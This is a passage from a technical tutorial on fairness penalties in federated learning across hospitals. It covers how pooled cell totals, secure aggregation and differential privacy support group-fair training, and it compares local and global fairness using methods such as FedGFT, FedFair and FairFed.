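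$$f_{\text{ind}}=\frac{1}{n_1n_2}\sum_y\left(n_{2y}Q_{1y}+n_{1y}Q_{2y}-2S_{1y}S_{2y}\right)$$

That makes twelve numbers per hospital.

### Outcomes measured on a scale

The totals work because a pair's weight is 1 if the outcomes match and 0 if they don't, so everyone in a cell has the same weights. For a measured outcome such as length of stay, Berk and colleagues' weight varies continuously with the difference in outcomes:

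$$e^{-(y_i-y_j)^2}=e^{-y_i^2}\cdot e^{-y_j^2}\cdot e^{2y_iy_j}$$

One hospital can compute the first factor for its own patient, and another hospital can compute the second for its own. The third factor depends on both patients' outcomes and can't be split into one factor per patient. In effect, each distinct length of stay becomes its own cell, and if a cell has only one patient, its total is that patient's score.

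The simplest remedy is to group the outcome into bands, such as up to two days, three to seven days and longer, and treat each band as a separate outcome. A closer approximation replaces the third factor with the series $\sum_m (2y_iy_j)^m/m!$, whose terms do separate. Each hospital then sends one set of weighted totals per term. For two patients who both stayed two standard deviations longer than average, the first 16 terms recover 99% of the weight.

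### Training a linear model

In logistic regression, a cell's score total follows from its feature totals, so the hospitals need to send totals only once, before training.

1. The hospitals agree on how to code and scale each feature. Li and colleagues standardised age and response time with the mean and standard deviation of the full cohort. A real federation can get both from each hospital's count, sum and sum of squares.
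2. For each of the four cells, every hospital sends the number of patients and the total of each feature. With seven features that is 4 × 8 = 32 numbers.
3. The server adds these up. Writing $X_{1y}$ and $X_{2y}$ for the pooled feature totals, it computes
$$v=\frac{1}{n_1n_2}\sum_y\left(n_{2y}X_{1y}-n_{1y}X_{2y}\right)$$
and sends $v$ to every hospital.
4. Each hospital adds $\lambda(v\cdot w)^2$, the group penalty of a linear model, to its own average loss. FedAvg then runs as usual.

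Every hospital adds the same term, and the FedAvg weights $n_k/n$ sum to 1, so the weighted average of the hospitals' losses is exactly the pooled loss plus the pooled penalty. The term contains no patient data apart from $v$, so it stays correct in every batch and after every local step. This is consistent with Rychener and colleagues' theorem, because $v$ carries information from all the hospitals.

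The outcome-separated penalty uses the same 32 numbers but makes two vectors from them, one for each outcome. The individual penalty also needs the totals of the pairwise products of features. Seven features have 28 distinct pairwise products, including squares, which brings the message to 144 numbers.

### Training a neural network

A neural network has no fixed $v$, so the score totals change whenever the weights do, and the hospitals have to recompute the totals in each round.

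1. The server sends out the current weights.
2. Each hospital scores all its training patients and returns the four counts and four score totals.
3. The server adds them up, computes $D$, and returns $D$ and the pooled counts.
4. Each hospital trains on its own loss plus a fairness term in which $D$ is a fixed number.

The term in step 4 comes from the gradient of the penalty, $2D\,\nabla D$. $D$ is a weighted sum of scores, $\sum_i c_is_i$, where a woman with outcome $y$ has the coefficient $n_{2y}/(n_1n_2)$ and a man $-n_{1y}/(n_1n_2)$. Hospital $k$ therefore minimises

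$$F_k(w)+2\lambda D\,\frac{n}{n_k}\sum_{i\in k}c_i\,s_i(w)$$

The factor $n/n_k$ cancels the weight that FedAvg later gives the hospital. In the example, the coefficients are 0.0030 and 0.0070 for women with good and poor outcomes, and −0.0015 and −0.0085 for men. The weighted scores sum to −0.088 at site A and −0.047 at site B, for a total of −0.135. Since $D$ is negative, training lowers the term by raising women's scores and lowering men's.

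If each hospital takes a single step on all its data, the combined update follows the true gradient. With more local steps, $D$ becomes out of date. The push on the scores doesn't weaken as the gap closes, so a strong penalty can carry $D$ past zero, and the next round pushes it back. Fewer or shorter local steps are the remedy if $D$ keeps changing sign from round to round. Out-of-date information also biases Rychener and colleagues' method, but the bias disappears at the start of each round, when the shared information is fresh. They proved that their method still converges at a rate of the same order as FedAvg's.

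Refreshing the totals adds an exchange to every round. The hospitals can avoid this by sending the totals along with their updated weights, but $D$ is then one round old. *Group Fair Federated Learning via Stochastic Kernel Regularization* likewise includes a time-delayed variant that needs fewer communication rounds. Sending the counts every time is also safer, although they do not change, because the server can then leave a hospital's patients out of both the counts and the totals if that hospital misses a round.

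The same totals work with Per-FedAvg, which gives each hospital a different final model. Each hospital computes its score totals with its own adapted weights, so $D$ measures the gap that patients across the federation would experience.

Penalties on the whole distribution of scores can't be computed from totals alone. Rychener and colleagues have the sites share a random sample of predictions from each group, and each site compares its own patients' scores with that sample. Fifty predictions were enough in their experiments.

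### FedGFT: the same idea for other fairness measures

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, worked out this approach for a broad class of measures and called the resulting method FedGFT. The measures have the form

$$F=\left|\frac{a}{b}-\frac{c}{d}\right|$$

For demographic parity, $a$ is the share of all patients who are women with a positive prediction, and $b$ is the share who are women. $c$ and $d$ are the corresponding shares for men. For equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates, all four shares include only patients who had the outcome.

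FedGFT requires that $b$ and $d$ do not depend on the model. Demographic parity and equal opportunity meet this requirement, but a comparison of how often positive predictions are correct does not, because its denominators are the numbers of positive predictions, which change as the model trains.

Each site computes $F_k=a_k/b-c_k/d$. It uses its own numerators but the pooled denominators, and this is what makes the sum come out right. With $w_k=n_k/n$, the signed gap over all patients is $\tilde F=\sum_kw_kF_k$. For a penalty $J(F)$, the gradient is

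$$\nabla J(F)=C\sum_kw_k\nabla F_k,\qquad C=\operatorname{sign}(\tilde F)\,J'(F)$$

Only $C$ depends on all the sites together, and it is a single number. When $J$ is the square, $C=2\tilde F$, which plays the same role as $2D$ above.

In the algorithm from *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, the participating sites start each round by computing $F_k$ with the current model, and the server combines the results into $C$. Each site then trains on its own loss plus $\lambda C F_k$, holding $C$ fixed, and the server averages the models as usual. In training, Wang and colleagues replace the share of positive predictions with the average predicted probability, which is smoother.

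FedGFT was tested on income data (48,842 people, grouped as white or non-white), reoffending data (6,172 defendants, grouped as women or men) and photographs of faces (10,000 for training, grouped as women or men). For the photographs, the model predicts whether the person is smiling. Each dataset was split among ten simulated sites, with three degrees of difference between the sites and 20 repetitions. The figures below are averages for the setting where the sites differed most, with gaps in percentage points. In local reweighting, each site adjusts the weights of its own records to balance the groups.

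| Data | Method | Accuracy (%) | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | FedAvg | 79.8 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| | Local reweighting | 79.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| | FedGFT | 80.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Reoffending | FedAvg | 57.4 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| | Local reweighting | 57.4 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| | FedGFT | 56.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Faces | FedAvg | 91.4 | 14.7 | 7.5 |
| | Local reweighting | 91.9 | 13.7 | 1.3 |
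| | FedGFT | 88.9 | 8.1 | 1.7 |

The results are clearest for income, where the gaps were much smaller and accuracy did not fall. Wang and colleagues call the overall loss of accuracy negligible, which understates the 2.5-point loss on the faces. Local reweighting also gave a slightly smaller equal opportunity gap and higher accuracy on the faces at all three degrees of difference between sites. The reoffending model was poor under every method when the sites differed this much, so its small gaps mean less.

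Most of these experiments used the plain gap, $J(F)=F$, as the penalty. $C$ is then +1 or −1, so training pushes equally hard on a large gap and a tiny one. Li and colleagues printed a similar unsquared penalty, but here the server reverses the push whenever the gap changes direction. On the reoffending data, the squared penalty left slightly larger average gaps (0.72 against 0.35 points for demographic parity with similar sites), but training was much more stable. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy or fairness between the two penalties and recommend the squared one.

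The FedGFT experiments also included sites that each held only one group, as a women's hospital would. Such a site cannot form pairs across groups. Li and colleagues suggest using synthetic data when a site is missing a group, but a penalty computed from pooled statistics does not need it. On the reoffending data, FedGFT reduced the demographic parity gap to 1.8 points with a penalty strength of 20, but accuracy was 61%, compared with 65% when sites held both groups. Raising the strength to 100 reduced the gap to 0.9 points and accuracy to 53%.

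Local steps may explain part of this drawback. At a site with only women, the easiest way to lower the fairness term is to move every score in the same direction by changing the model's constant. This doesn't change the gap once all sites share the constant, but it makes the sites' models diverge between rounds.

### When each batch computes its own penalty

FairFML, which Li and colleagues tested on cardiac arrest patients, exchanges no totals. Each site replaces its ordinary loss with the penalised loss and trains in batches of 128 patients. Their description implies that the penalty covers only pairs within a batch. The training data of all the sites would fill about 41 batches, so each pass puts only about one cross pair in 41 in the same batch. Reshuffling the records puts other pairs in the same batch on later passes, but it never pairs patients from different sites.

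At the cohort's outcome rate, a batch contains about 14 patients with good outcomes, roughly 6 women and 8 men. Let $\hat D$ be the batch's estimate of the site's $D$. Even if $\hat D$ is right on average, its square is not:

$$E[\hat D^2]=D^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat D)$$

Chance differences between the women and men in a batch can have either sign, but squaring makes them all positive. The batch penalty is therefore too large, on average, by the variance of the estimated difference.

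The error can be larger than the penalty. If scores within each cell have a standard deviation of 1.5, the variance for the group penalty is about 0.05, nearly three times the penalty of 0.018 in the two-site example. For the good-outcome term of the outcome-separated penalty, the variance is then about 0.68, about as much as a true gap of 0.8 would add.

This excess also changes what the model learns. For one outcome, it equals $\sigma_{1y}^2/b_{1y}+\sigma_{2y}^2/b_{2y}$, where $b_{1y}$ and $b_{2y}$ are the numbers of women and men with that outcome in the batch. These are the variance terms of the individual penalty, divided by the size of the batch's cells. Training can reduce them by giving patients with the same outcome more similar scores, whatever their gender. A squared batch penalty thus includes a dose of the individual penalty, and the dose is largest for the rarest outcome. (If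 FairFML's code really omits the square, as the printed formula does, this bias does not arise, but the problems of an unsquared penalty do.)

Some batches may contain no women with good outcomes, and the outcome-separated penalty is undefined for them. At Li and colleagues' smallest site, this would happen in about one batch in fifty if women and men had equal outcome rates.

Holding $D$ fixed during the round removes the bias, because the fairness term is then a weighted sum over patients, which a random batch estimates correctly on average. Larger batches also help, since using ten times as many patients cuts the variance to a tenth.

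*FedFair* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that averaging the sites' gaps before applying the penalty or constraint makes a large difference. It measures the gap between groups in average loss among people with the same outcome, and compares requiring a small gap at every site with requiring only that the average of the sites' gaps be small. If the $N$ sites have similar people, the variance of that average is $1/N$ of the average variance at a single site. On reoffending data divided evenly among 20 sites, logistic regression had an equal opportunity gap of 0.21 and accuracy of 0.69 with separate constraints, compared with a gap of 0.05 and accuracy of 0.67 with a single constraint on the average.

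Averaging the hospitals' gaps does not give the pooled gap, as sites A and B showed. It also gives a hospital with three recovering women as much influence as one with three hundred. Sharing cell totals avoids both problems but reveals more about each hospital.

### What the totals reveal

Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Group Fairness in Cross-Device Federated Learning*, describe the basic conflict between reducing bias, which requires the sensitive attributes of everyone taking part, and federated learning, which exists to keep such data private. Researchers disagree about how much sharing simple counts threatens privacy. Rychener and colleagues consider it generally uncontroversial for a site to share how many people it has from each group. Chu and colleagues treat sharing even the proportions as a breach of privacy, although the gap each site sends in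 their own method also reveals something about its patients.

Small cells pose the greatest privacy risk. If only one woman at a hospital recovered, the feature totals for her cell are her record, including her age, her response time and whether she received adrenaline. Larger cells can also reveal patients' data. Five of the seven features in the cardiac arrest model are yes-or-no, so their totals are counts. If a cell has 15 women and the total for adrenaline is 15, all of them received it. If a hospital sends new totals after one patient withdraws, the difference between the old and new totals is that patient's record.

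Sending score totals instead of feature totals offers little protection in a linear model. The server knows the weights, so each round's total gives it one equation in the seven unknown feature totals. After seven rounds with sufficiently different weights, the server can solve for all of them.

### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sums over hospitals, and secure aggregation lets it compute them without access to any individual hospital's numbers. The standard protocol is SecAgg, which Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017. *LightSecAgg* (2021) reviews it as a baseline.

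1. Every two hospitals agree on a secret number, or seed. *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) describes doing this with a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Each hospital publishes one key and keeps another private. Combining its own private key with the other's public key gives both hospitals the same seed, which the server cannot work out.
2. Both hospitals feed the seed into a random number generator and get the same list of random numbers. One hospital adds these to its totals and the other subtracts them.
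3. Each hospital adds a second mask from a seed of its own. It splits this seed and its private key into pieces and gives one piece of each to every other hospital. A set number of pieces is enough to rebuild the secret, and fewer reveal nothing.
4. The hospitals upload their masked totals and the server adds them. As the survey *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022) explains, the pairwise masks cancel in the sum.
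5. The server collects pieces from the hospitals that are still connected. It rebuilds the private seeds of those that sent totals and the pairwise seeds of those that dropped out, then subtracts the masks that remain.

Suppose three hospitals have 10, 5 and 8 women with good outcomes and keep only the last three digits of every result. The first two share the mask 417, the first and third share 52, and the second and third share 301. Leaving out the private masks, the first hospital sends 10 + 417 + 52 = 479. The second sends 5 − 417 + 301 = −111, which becomes 889, and the third sends 8 − 52 − 301 = −345, which becomes 655. The three messages look random, but they add to 2,023, and the last three digits give the correct sum of 23. Score totals work the same way after rounding to a fixed number of decimals.

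The private mask protects a hospital whose message arrives late. *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) explains that the server might assume the hospital has dropped out and rebuild its pairwise masks. Without the private mask, the server could then read the message when it arrived.

SecAgg's overhead matters little for hospitals, because 49 of them form only 1,176 pairs and the message for a linear model has only 32 numbers. The survey considers that overhead too high for very large federations, and *LightSecAgg* identifies the rebuilding of masks as the bottleneck.

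Two hospitals gain nothing from secure aggregation, because each can subtract its own totals from the sum to get the other's. With three, any two that collude can work out the third's totals. The protocol also leaves the pooled totals visible, so it doesn't protect a patient who is the only one in a cell across the whole federation.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects the published totals themselves by adding random noise. A procedure has this property if changing one patient's record multiplies the probability of any result by at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ give stronger protection. If one patient can change a number by at most $\Delta$, the usual recipe adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

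$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, this is 4.8 times $\Delta$.

In the two-site example, the scores of the 15 women with good outcomes total 13. Adding or removing a patient changes the count by 1, so the count gets noise with a standard deviation of 4.8. If the hospitals limit scores to between −3 and 3, one patient can change the total by up to 3, so the noise added to the total has a standard deviation of 14.5. Dividing by 15 gives a standard deviation of about 1.0 for the noise in the average score, which is 0.87. That is about twice the 0.47 gap between women and men with good outcomes.

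The added noise matters much less in larger cells. Its effect on the average is inversely proportional to the number of patients, while sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the two are equal at about 94 patients, and sampling error is larger beyond that. A federation that wants this protection should therefore count the women with the rarer outcome before it starts.

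These figures are for a single release of one number. Repeating the release over ten rounds with the same overall protection requires noise $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as large. Sending a linear model's feature totals once avoids this increase, but the noise still has to cover each patient's contribution to a count and seven totals. Any error in $v$ also lasts for the whole training run. If six hospitals each add enough noise to protect their own totals, the noise in the sum is 2.4 times as large as for a single dataset. With secure aggregation, each hospital can add a sixth of the variance because the server sees only the sum.

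Squaring a noisy $D$ adds the variance of the noise, the same problem as with a batch estimate. Using the noisy $D$ only as the fixed multiplier $2D$ again avoids the bias. In Rychener and colleagues' method, adding Gaussian noise to the shared predictions makes the comparison between distributions coarser on average. Training still pushes the groups together but becomes less sensitive to fine differences.

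*Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) combines all three requirements in a method called FDP-Fair. The sites first produce noisy estimates of each patient's probability of the outcome. The server then keeps the demographic parity gap below a target $\alpha$ by choosing different thresholds for the two groups, rather than by using a penalty.

To choose the thresholds, the server needs the gap at many candidate values, and adding fresh noise for each one would soon obscure the data. Each site instead divides the range of values into intervals by repeated halving, counts its patients in every interval, and adds noise to each count. One patient affects only one interval at each level of halving, and the server can find the count above any candidate by adding the counts from a few intervals.

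Xue and Yu prove that the gap exceeds $\alpha$ by at most an error term that shrinks as the data grow. They also split the loss of accuracy into four parts: the difficulty of the prediction task, privacy in the prediction step, fairness, and privacy in the fairness step. With $S$ sites of $N$ patients each, the last part depends on $1/\sqrt{SN^2\varepsilon^2}$, which grows with the square root of the number of sites when the total number of patients is fixed. In their simulations with 7,200 data points in all, the error rate also rose as they divided the data among more sites, from one up to five.

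The method's guarantees depend on every site drawing its patients from the same population. Xue and Yu simulated several sites with artificial data, but they used only one site in their tests on real data, which covered income and law school admission. A hospital would also have to know a patient's gender at the bedside to choose the threshold, which it would not need to know with a fairness penalty.

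The noise formula for their simpler, single-site method shows that rare outcomes require more noise. The method adds noise to the gap in positive predictions with a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/(m\varepsilon)$, where $m$ is the size of the smaller group. For a gap in true positive rates with 15 women in the smaller cell, and with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as before, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.65. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 194 women with the outcome.

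### Hospitals that do not record the attribute

A hospital that does not record the sensitive attribute cannot compute cell totals, but it can still take part. If the model is linear, the hospital can apply the full penalty, because $(v\cdot w)^2$ involves only the weights and the vector that the server sends. If the model is a neural network, the hospital trains on the ordinary loss while the other hospitals supply the fairness term. Either way, $D$ describes only the patients whose group is known. If that hospital's patients differ from the rest, the gap among them could be larger, and nobody could measure it.

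Hospitals often record the attribute for only some patients. Leaving out the incomplete records is reasonable if the attribute is missing at random, but it may not be. For instance, staff may have less time to ask about ethnicity when a patient is dying, and then the cells for poor outcomes would lack the sickest patients. Each hospital should therefore also report how many patients with each outcome have no recorded group.

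Guessing the attribute from other features can distort the measured gap. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of women and men, and the guess is wrong for a share $e$ of each, regardless of their scores. The measured gap is then $1-2e$ times the true one. With 20% wrong, a gap of 0.5 is measured as 0.3, and a squared penalty shrinks to 36% of its proper value. If the guess relies on features that also affect the score, the measured gap can be too large or too small. Xue and Yu suggest predicting the attribute when it is available in training but not when the model is in use. That still requires patients whose group is known, who can also be used to estimate how often the guess is wrong.

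For patients who object to disclosing their group, Xue and Yu point to methods that release only a noisy version of it. If the procedure reverses the recorded group with a known probability $e$, and the two groups are equally large, the server can correct the measured gap on average by dividing it by $1-2e$. Protection at $\varepsilon=1$ requires reversing the group in 27% of records, and the correction then more than doubles the standard error. Where neither approach is acceptable, the hospital can ask a random sample of patients for the attribute and scale up the sample's cell totals to represent all its patients, but the number of sampled patients in the smallest cell limits the precision of the gap.

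## Choosing between fairness in each hospital and fairness over all patients

Hospitals that share cell totals can penalise the gap between women and men over all their patients, an aim researchers call global fairness. If they share only model weights, each hospital can still penalise the gap among its own patients, which is called local fairness. A model can achieve either kind of fairness while failing badly at the other.

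### Fair in each hospital, unfair overall

Take 200 invented patients who all had the same outcome.

| | Women | Men | Score of every patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 90 | 0.8 |

Women and men in the same hospital have the same score, so both local penalties are zero. Across both hospitals, women average 0.26 and men 0.74, which gives $D$ = −0.48 and a pooled penalty of 0.23. Of the 10,000 pairs of one woman and one man, 1,800 (18%) lie within one hospital, and the local penalties depend only on these. In another 8,100, a woman from hospital A is paired with a man from hospital B, whose score is 0.6 higher.

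*Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* describes admissions to two college departments. One admits 20% of its applicants of either gender, and the other admits 80%. Most women apply to the stricter department and most men to the other, so the college admits 26% of women and 74% of men overall, an example of Simpson's paradox.

The pooled penalty can also be zero when the model treats groups differently within each hospital. Suppose each hospital has 50 women and 50 men. At hospital A the model scores women 0.2 and men 0.8, and at hospital B it does the reverse. Both groups average 0.5 overall, so the pooled penalty is zero despite a gap of 0.6 at each hospital. *Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* (Makhija, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a treatment model that favours younger patients at one hospital and older patients at another.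 *GLOCALFAIR* (2024) warns that a model can be fair within each hospital but unfair overall, or the reverse, and proposes training it to reduce both gaps at once.

A short calculation separates the two effects. Among patients with a given outcome, let $p_k$ be the share of all women who are at hospital $k$ and $q_k$ the share of all men. Let $m_{1k}$ and $m_{2k}$ be the women's and men's average scores there. The pooled gap is then

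$$m_1-m_2=\sum_k p_k\,(m_{1k}-m_{2k})+\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\,m_{2k}$$

The first sum is the average local gap, weighted by each hospital's share of all the women. The second differs from zero only if women and men are distributed differently across hospitals and the model scores patients differently at those hospitals. In the table, the first sum is zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.48.

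This matters when hospitals adjust a shared model. A single constant $w_0$ rarely suits every hospital, but giving each hospital its own can widen the pooled gap. For example, if hospital B adds 0.5 to every score, its local gap stays at zero, but the pooled gap widens from −0.48 to −0.88.

### How far apart the two gaps can be

Wang and colleagues prove that neither kind of fairness implies the other. For any number $C$ below 1, a model can have no gap at any site but a global gap of at least $C$, or no global gap but a gap of at least $C$ at every site.

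They also prove an upper limit for the measures that FedGFT can handle. If no site has a gap above $\alpha$, the global gap is at most $\alpha+\beta$, where $\beta$ is a heterogeneity coefficient:

$$\beta=\max_k\left|\frac{d}{b}\cdot\frac{b_k}{d_k}-1\right|$$

Here $b$ and $d$ are the pooled denominators from FedGFT (for demographic parity, the shares of patients who are women and men), and $b_k$ and $d_k$ are the corresponding values at hospital $k$.

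The expression inside the bars equals $p_k/q_k-1$, which compares a hospital's share of all the women with its share of all the men. It is zero if both groups are spread over the hospitals in the same proportions. Hospital A has 90% of the women and 10% of the men, so its value is 9 − 1 = 8. Hospital B has the rest, so its value is |1/9 − 1| ≈ 0.89. The coefficient is the larger of the two, 8.

A limit of 8 is no use for a gap that can't exceed 1. Wang and colleagues call the limit tight when the coefficient is small, but it can be loose even then. Two equally large hospitals with 45% and 55% women have a coefficient of 0.22. The formula for the pooled gap gives a better limit for the same measures:

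$$\text{global gap}\le\alpha+\tfrac12\sum_k|p_k-q_k|$$

The added term is 0.10 for those two hospitals and 0.8 for the pair in the table, and it is never larger than $\beta$. Multiplying it by the difference between the highest and lowest positive rates among the hospitals tightens the limit further. With rates of 20% and 80%, this gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which equals the gap in the admissions example. The added term depends only on patient counts, so a federation can compute it before training to see how much local fairness could achieve.

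Another of their theorems needs a correction. According to the theorem, a model has no global gap, whatever the hospitals' relative sizes, only if the positive rate is the same for both groups and across all hospitals. But suppose women make up half the patients at two hospitals, and the model predicts positive for 20% of each group at one and 80% of each group at the other. The pooled rates for women and men are then equal whatever the hospitals' sizes. The proof sets every entry of a matrix to zero, although it only needs each entry and the one across the diagonal from it to sum to zero. The correct condition is that no hospital has a local gap and that any two hospitals have either the same positive rate or the same ratio of women to men.

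### What local penalties cost a linear model

In logistic regression, the pooled group penalty is $(v\cdot w)^2$, where $v$ comes from the pooled cell averages. If each hospital computes the penalty on its own patients, it gets its own vector $v_k$, and FedAvg minimises the average

$$\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(v_k\cdot w)^2$$

At a very large $\lambda$, $v_k\cdot w$ has to be zero for every hospital. Each hospital therefore removes one direction in which the weights can vary, unless its vector is a linear combination of the others'. With seven features, six hospitals can leave only one direction, which fixes the ratios between all seven weights whether or not the resulting model predicts anything. A seventh hospital can force every weight to zero. The outcome-separated penalty has two vectors per hospital, so four hospitals can force every weight to zero. The pooled penalties remove one direction,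 or two if outcome-separated, however many hospitals take part.

An example with two hospitals and two features is enough to show the effect. It uses the invented weights of +1.8 for a treatable rhythm and −1.5 for adrenaline, and the two hospitals have the same number of patients in each cell.

| | Rhythm entry of $v$ | Adrenaline entry of $v$ | $D$ with weights +1.8 and −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
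| Hospital A | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Hospital B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.114 |
| Pooled | −0.06 | −0.08 | +0.012 |

The pooled gap is already almost zero, and raising the rhythm weight to +2.0 closes it. Local penalties require a much larger change. The rhythm weight has to be −0.6 times the adrenaline weight at hospital A and −5 times at hospital B. Both conditions hold only if both weights are zero, so a strong local penalty makes the model drop both features. The pooled penalty lets the model keep them, but with the rhythm weight at +2.0, $D$ is −0.11 at hospital A and +0.11 at hospital B.

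An average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. The local penalty here is 0.0105, of which 0.0001 comes from the average gap and 0.0104 from the variation in the gap between hospitals. Averaging local penalties therefore penalizes differences between the hospitals' gaps as well as a gap they share.

Some of that disagreement is sampling error. Even if every hospital drew its patients from the same population, the vectors $v_k$ would differ, and a very strong penalty would still remove one direction per hospital. The same excess occurs with penalties computed batch by batch, but it is smaller here because a hospital has more patients than a batch.

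The conflict disappears if hospitals don't have to use the same weights. A hospital with its own copy of the model only has to satisfy its own $v_k$, which leaves that copy six free directions. But two patients with identical features can then get different scores at different hospitals.

### Where the two aims agree

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, split the two gaps into a shared part and two separate parts. They measure a gap in bits, as the mutual information between a person's group $Z$ and the prediction $\hat Y$. This is zero if the prediction reveals nothing about the group. It is 1 if the prediction reveals the group completely and the two groups are equally large. The local gap is the same quantity computed within each site $S$ and averaged over people:

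$$I(Z;\hat Y)=\text{unique}+\text{redundant},\qquad I(Z;\hat Y\mid S)=\text{unique}+\text{masked}$$

Unique disparity is the part shared by the global and local gaps. A model that gives a positive prediction to all men and no women at every site has only unique disparity if both groups are spread evenly across sites. Redundant disparity is the part of the global gap that a person's site accounts for. If the model predicts positive for everyone at hospital B and nobody at hospital A, the redundant disparity is 0.53 bits and the other two parts are zero. Masked disparity consists of local gaps that cancel when the sites are combined.

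Formally, the unique part is the smallest local gap across all joint distributions that preserve the relationship between group and prediction and the relationship between group and site. The other parts follow by subtraction. Hamman and Dutta prove that the redundant part is at most $I(Z;S)$, the information that a person's site gives about their group. If $I(Z;S)$ is zero, removing the local gap also removes the global gap. In the two-hospital example, $I(Z;S)$ is 0.53 bits, and the redundant part equals this limit. The results also hold if each site adapts the model, because they depend only on the final predictions.

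They then tested the effect of a local penalty. They trained a small neural network to predict income from US census records split between two simulated sites, with and without a demographic parity penalty at each site. The gaps are in bits.

| How the data were split | Penalty at each site | Local gap | Global gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups spread evenly | No | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| | Yes | 0.006 | 0.006 |
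| One site mostly women, one mostly men | No | 0.001 | 0.043 |
| | Yes | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Gender linked to income in opposite ways | No | 0.176 | 0.032 |
| | Yes | 0.094 | 0.042 |

A gap of 0.036 bits allows a demographic parity difference of up to about 0.25 in these data, according to a formula in the same paper. Hamman and Dutta conclude that the local penalty worked only when the groups were evenly spread and made disparities worse in the other two cases. This holds for the global gap, but in the last case the penalty nearly halved the local gap, which was much larger. The smaller changes may be noise, because the table gives one figure per setting and no error bars. It also covers only one penalty strength.

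### How much accuracy each aim costs

*The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets separate limits on the gap between groups in each hospital and the gap over all patients. The hospitals first train a model with FedAvg. Each then sends the server the number of patients in each group with each diagnosis, and how many of them the model classified correctly. The server solves a linear program for the rates of correct diagnosis that maximise accuracy within these limits. To reach those rates, each hospital keeps the model's prediction with a certain probability and otherwise substitutes a fixed diagnosis.

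The experiment used about 10,000 skin images covering four diagnoses. Its sites were five age groups rather than hospitals. The gap is the largest difference between women and men in the rate of correct diagnosis.

| Limits applied | Accuracy (%) | Average local gap | Global gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 75.4 | 0.421 | 0.198 |
| Global only | 74.9 | 0.241 | 0.048 |
| Local only | 69.5 | 0.116 | 0.161 |
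| Both | 69.4 | 0.113 | 0.056 |

Enforcing global fairness lowered accuracy by half a point, and enforcing local fairness lowered it by about six. Adding the global limit to the local ones reduced accuracy very little further. On census data about income and public health insurance, the three kinds of limits gave accuracies within 0.2 points of each other. On the insurance data, though, the global limit alone widened the average local gap from 0.103 to 0.163.

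Duan and colleagues also varied the share of women at each site in the skin data. Reducing both gaps from 0.3 to 0.05 lowered accuracy by 5.5% of its initial value when the share was 40% at every site, and by 8.1% when it ranged from 10% to 90%.

These estimates of the minimum loss are probably too high, because the linear program includes only mixtures of the model's predictions and fixed answers, and a better predictor may exist outside that set. The method is also hard to justify in clinical care, because it randomly selects which patients get a diagnosis that ignores their image.

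*FedFACT* gives each fairness limit a multiplier, which rises while the model exceeds that limit. The server updates the multipliers for the global limits, and each site updates those for its local limits. In the version that works during training, the multipliers change how heavily each kind of error is penalized for each group at each site, and every site blends the shared model with a local one. Another version adjusts the probabilities that an already trained model outputs.

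The clearest comparison comes from income data divided among five simulated sites, each with a different link between group and income. FedAvg had an accuracy of 85.3%, a global demographic parity difference of 0.160 and a largest local difference of 0.236. With only global limits during training, FedFACT had an accuracy of 82.1%, and the global and largest local differences were 0.012 and 0.096. With both global and local limits, its accuracy was 81.2%, and the differences were 0.006 and 0.024. Adding local limits lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, much less than in the skin data.

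The limits don't carry over exactly to new data. On reoffending data with two sites, setting both limits to zero still left a global difference of 0.041 and a largest local difference of 0.073 in the test set. None of the four datasets in the FedFACT experiments came from hospitals, so a clinical federation has to test on its own data what it would give up for local fairness.

### Reweighting the sites

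The simplest remedy leaves the model alone and changes how much each hospital counts in the average. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *FairFed*, let each site reduce its own gap by whatever method it likes. In each round, the server uses secure aggregation to compute the global gap $F$, and each site compares it with its local gap $F_k$. The weights then change according to

$$\Delta_k=|F-F_k|,\qquad \omega_k\leftarrow\omega_k-\rho\,(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)$$

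where $\bar\Delta$ is the average of the $\Delta_k$ and $\rho$ sets the speed. The weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If a site has no patients in one of the groups, its difference in accuracy from the federation replaces the difference in gaps.

The rule gives more weight to sites whose gap is close to the global one, and these are not necessarily the fairest. Suppose the global gap is 0.20 and three sites have gaps of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.24. Their distances from the global gap, $\Delta_k$, are 0.18, 0 and 0.04, so the nearly fair site loses weight and the other two gain. In the two-hospital example, both local gaps are zero, so both hospitals are 0.48 away from the global gap. FairFed leaves their weights unchanged because neither distance differs from the average.

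Ezzeldin and colleagues report significantly fairer models, particularly when sites differ greatly. Tests by developers of rival methods are mixed:

- On the insurance data, Duan and colleagues found that FairFed cut the global gap from 0.062 to 0.003, while the average local gap fell only from 0.103 to 0.091.
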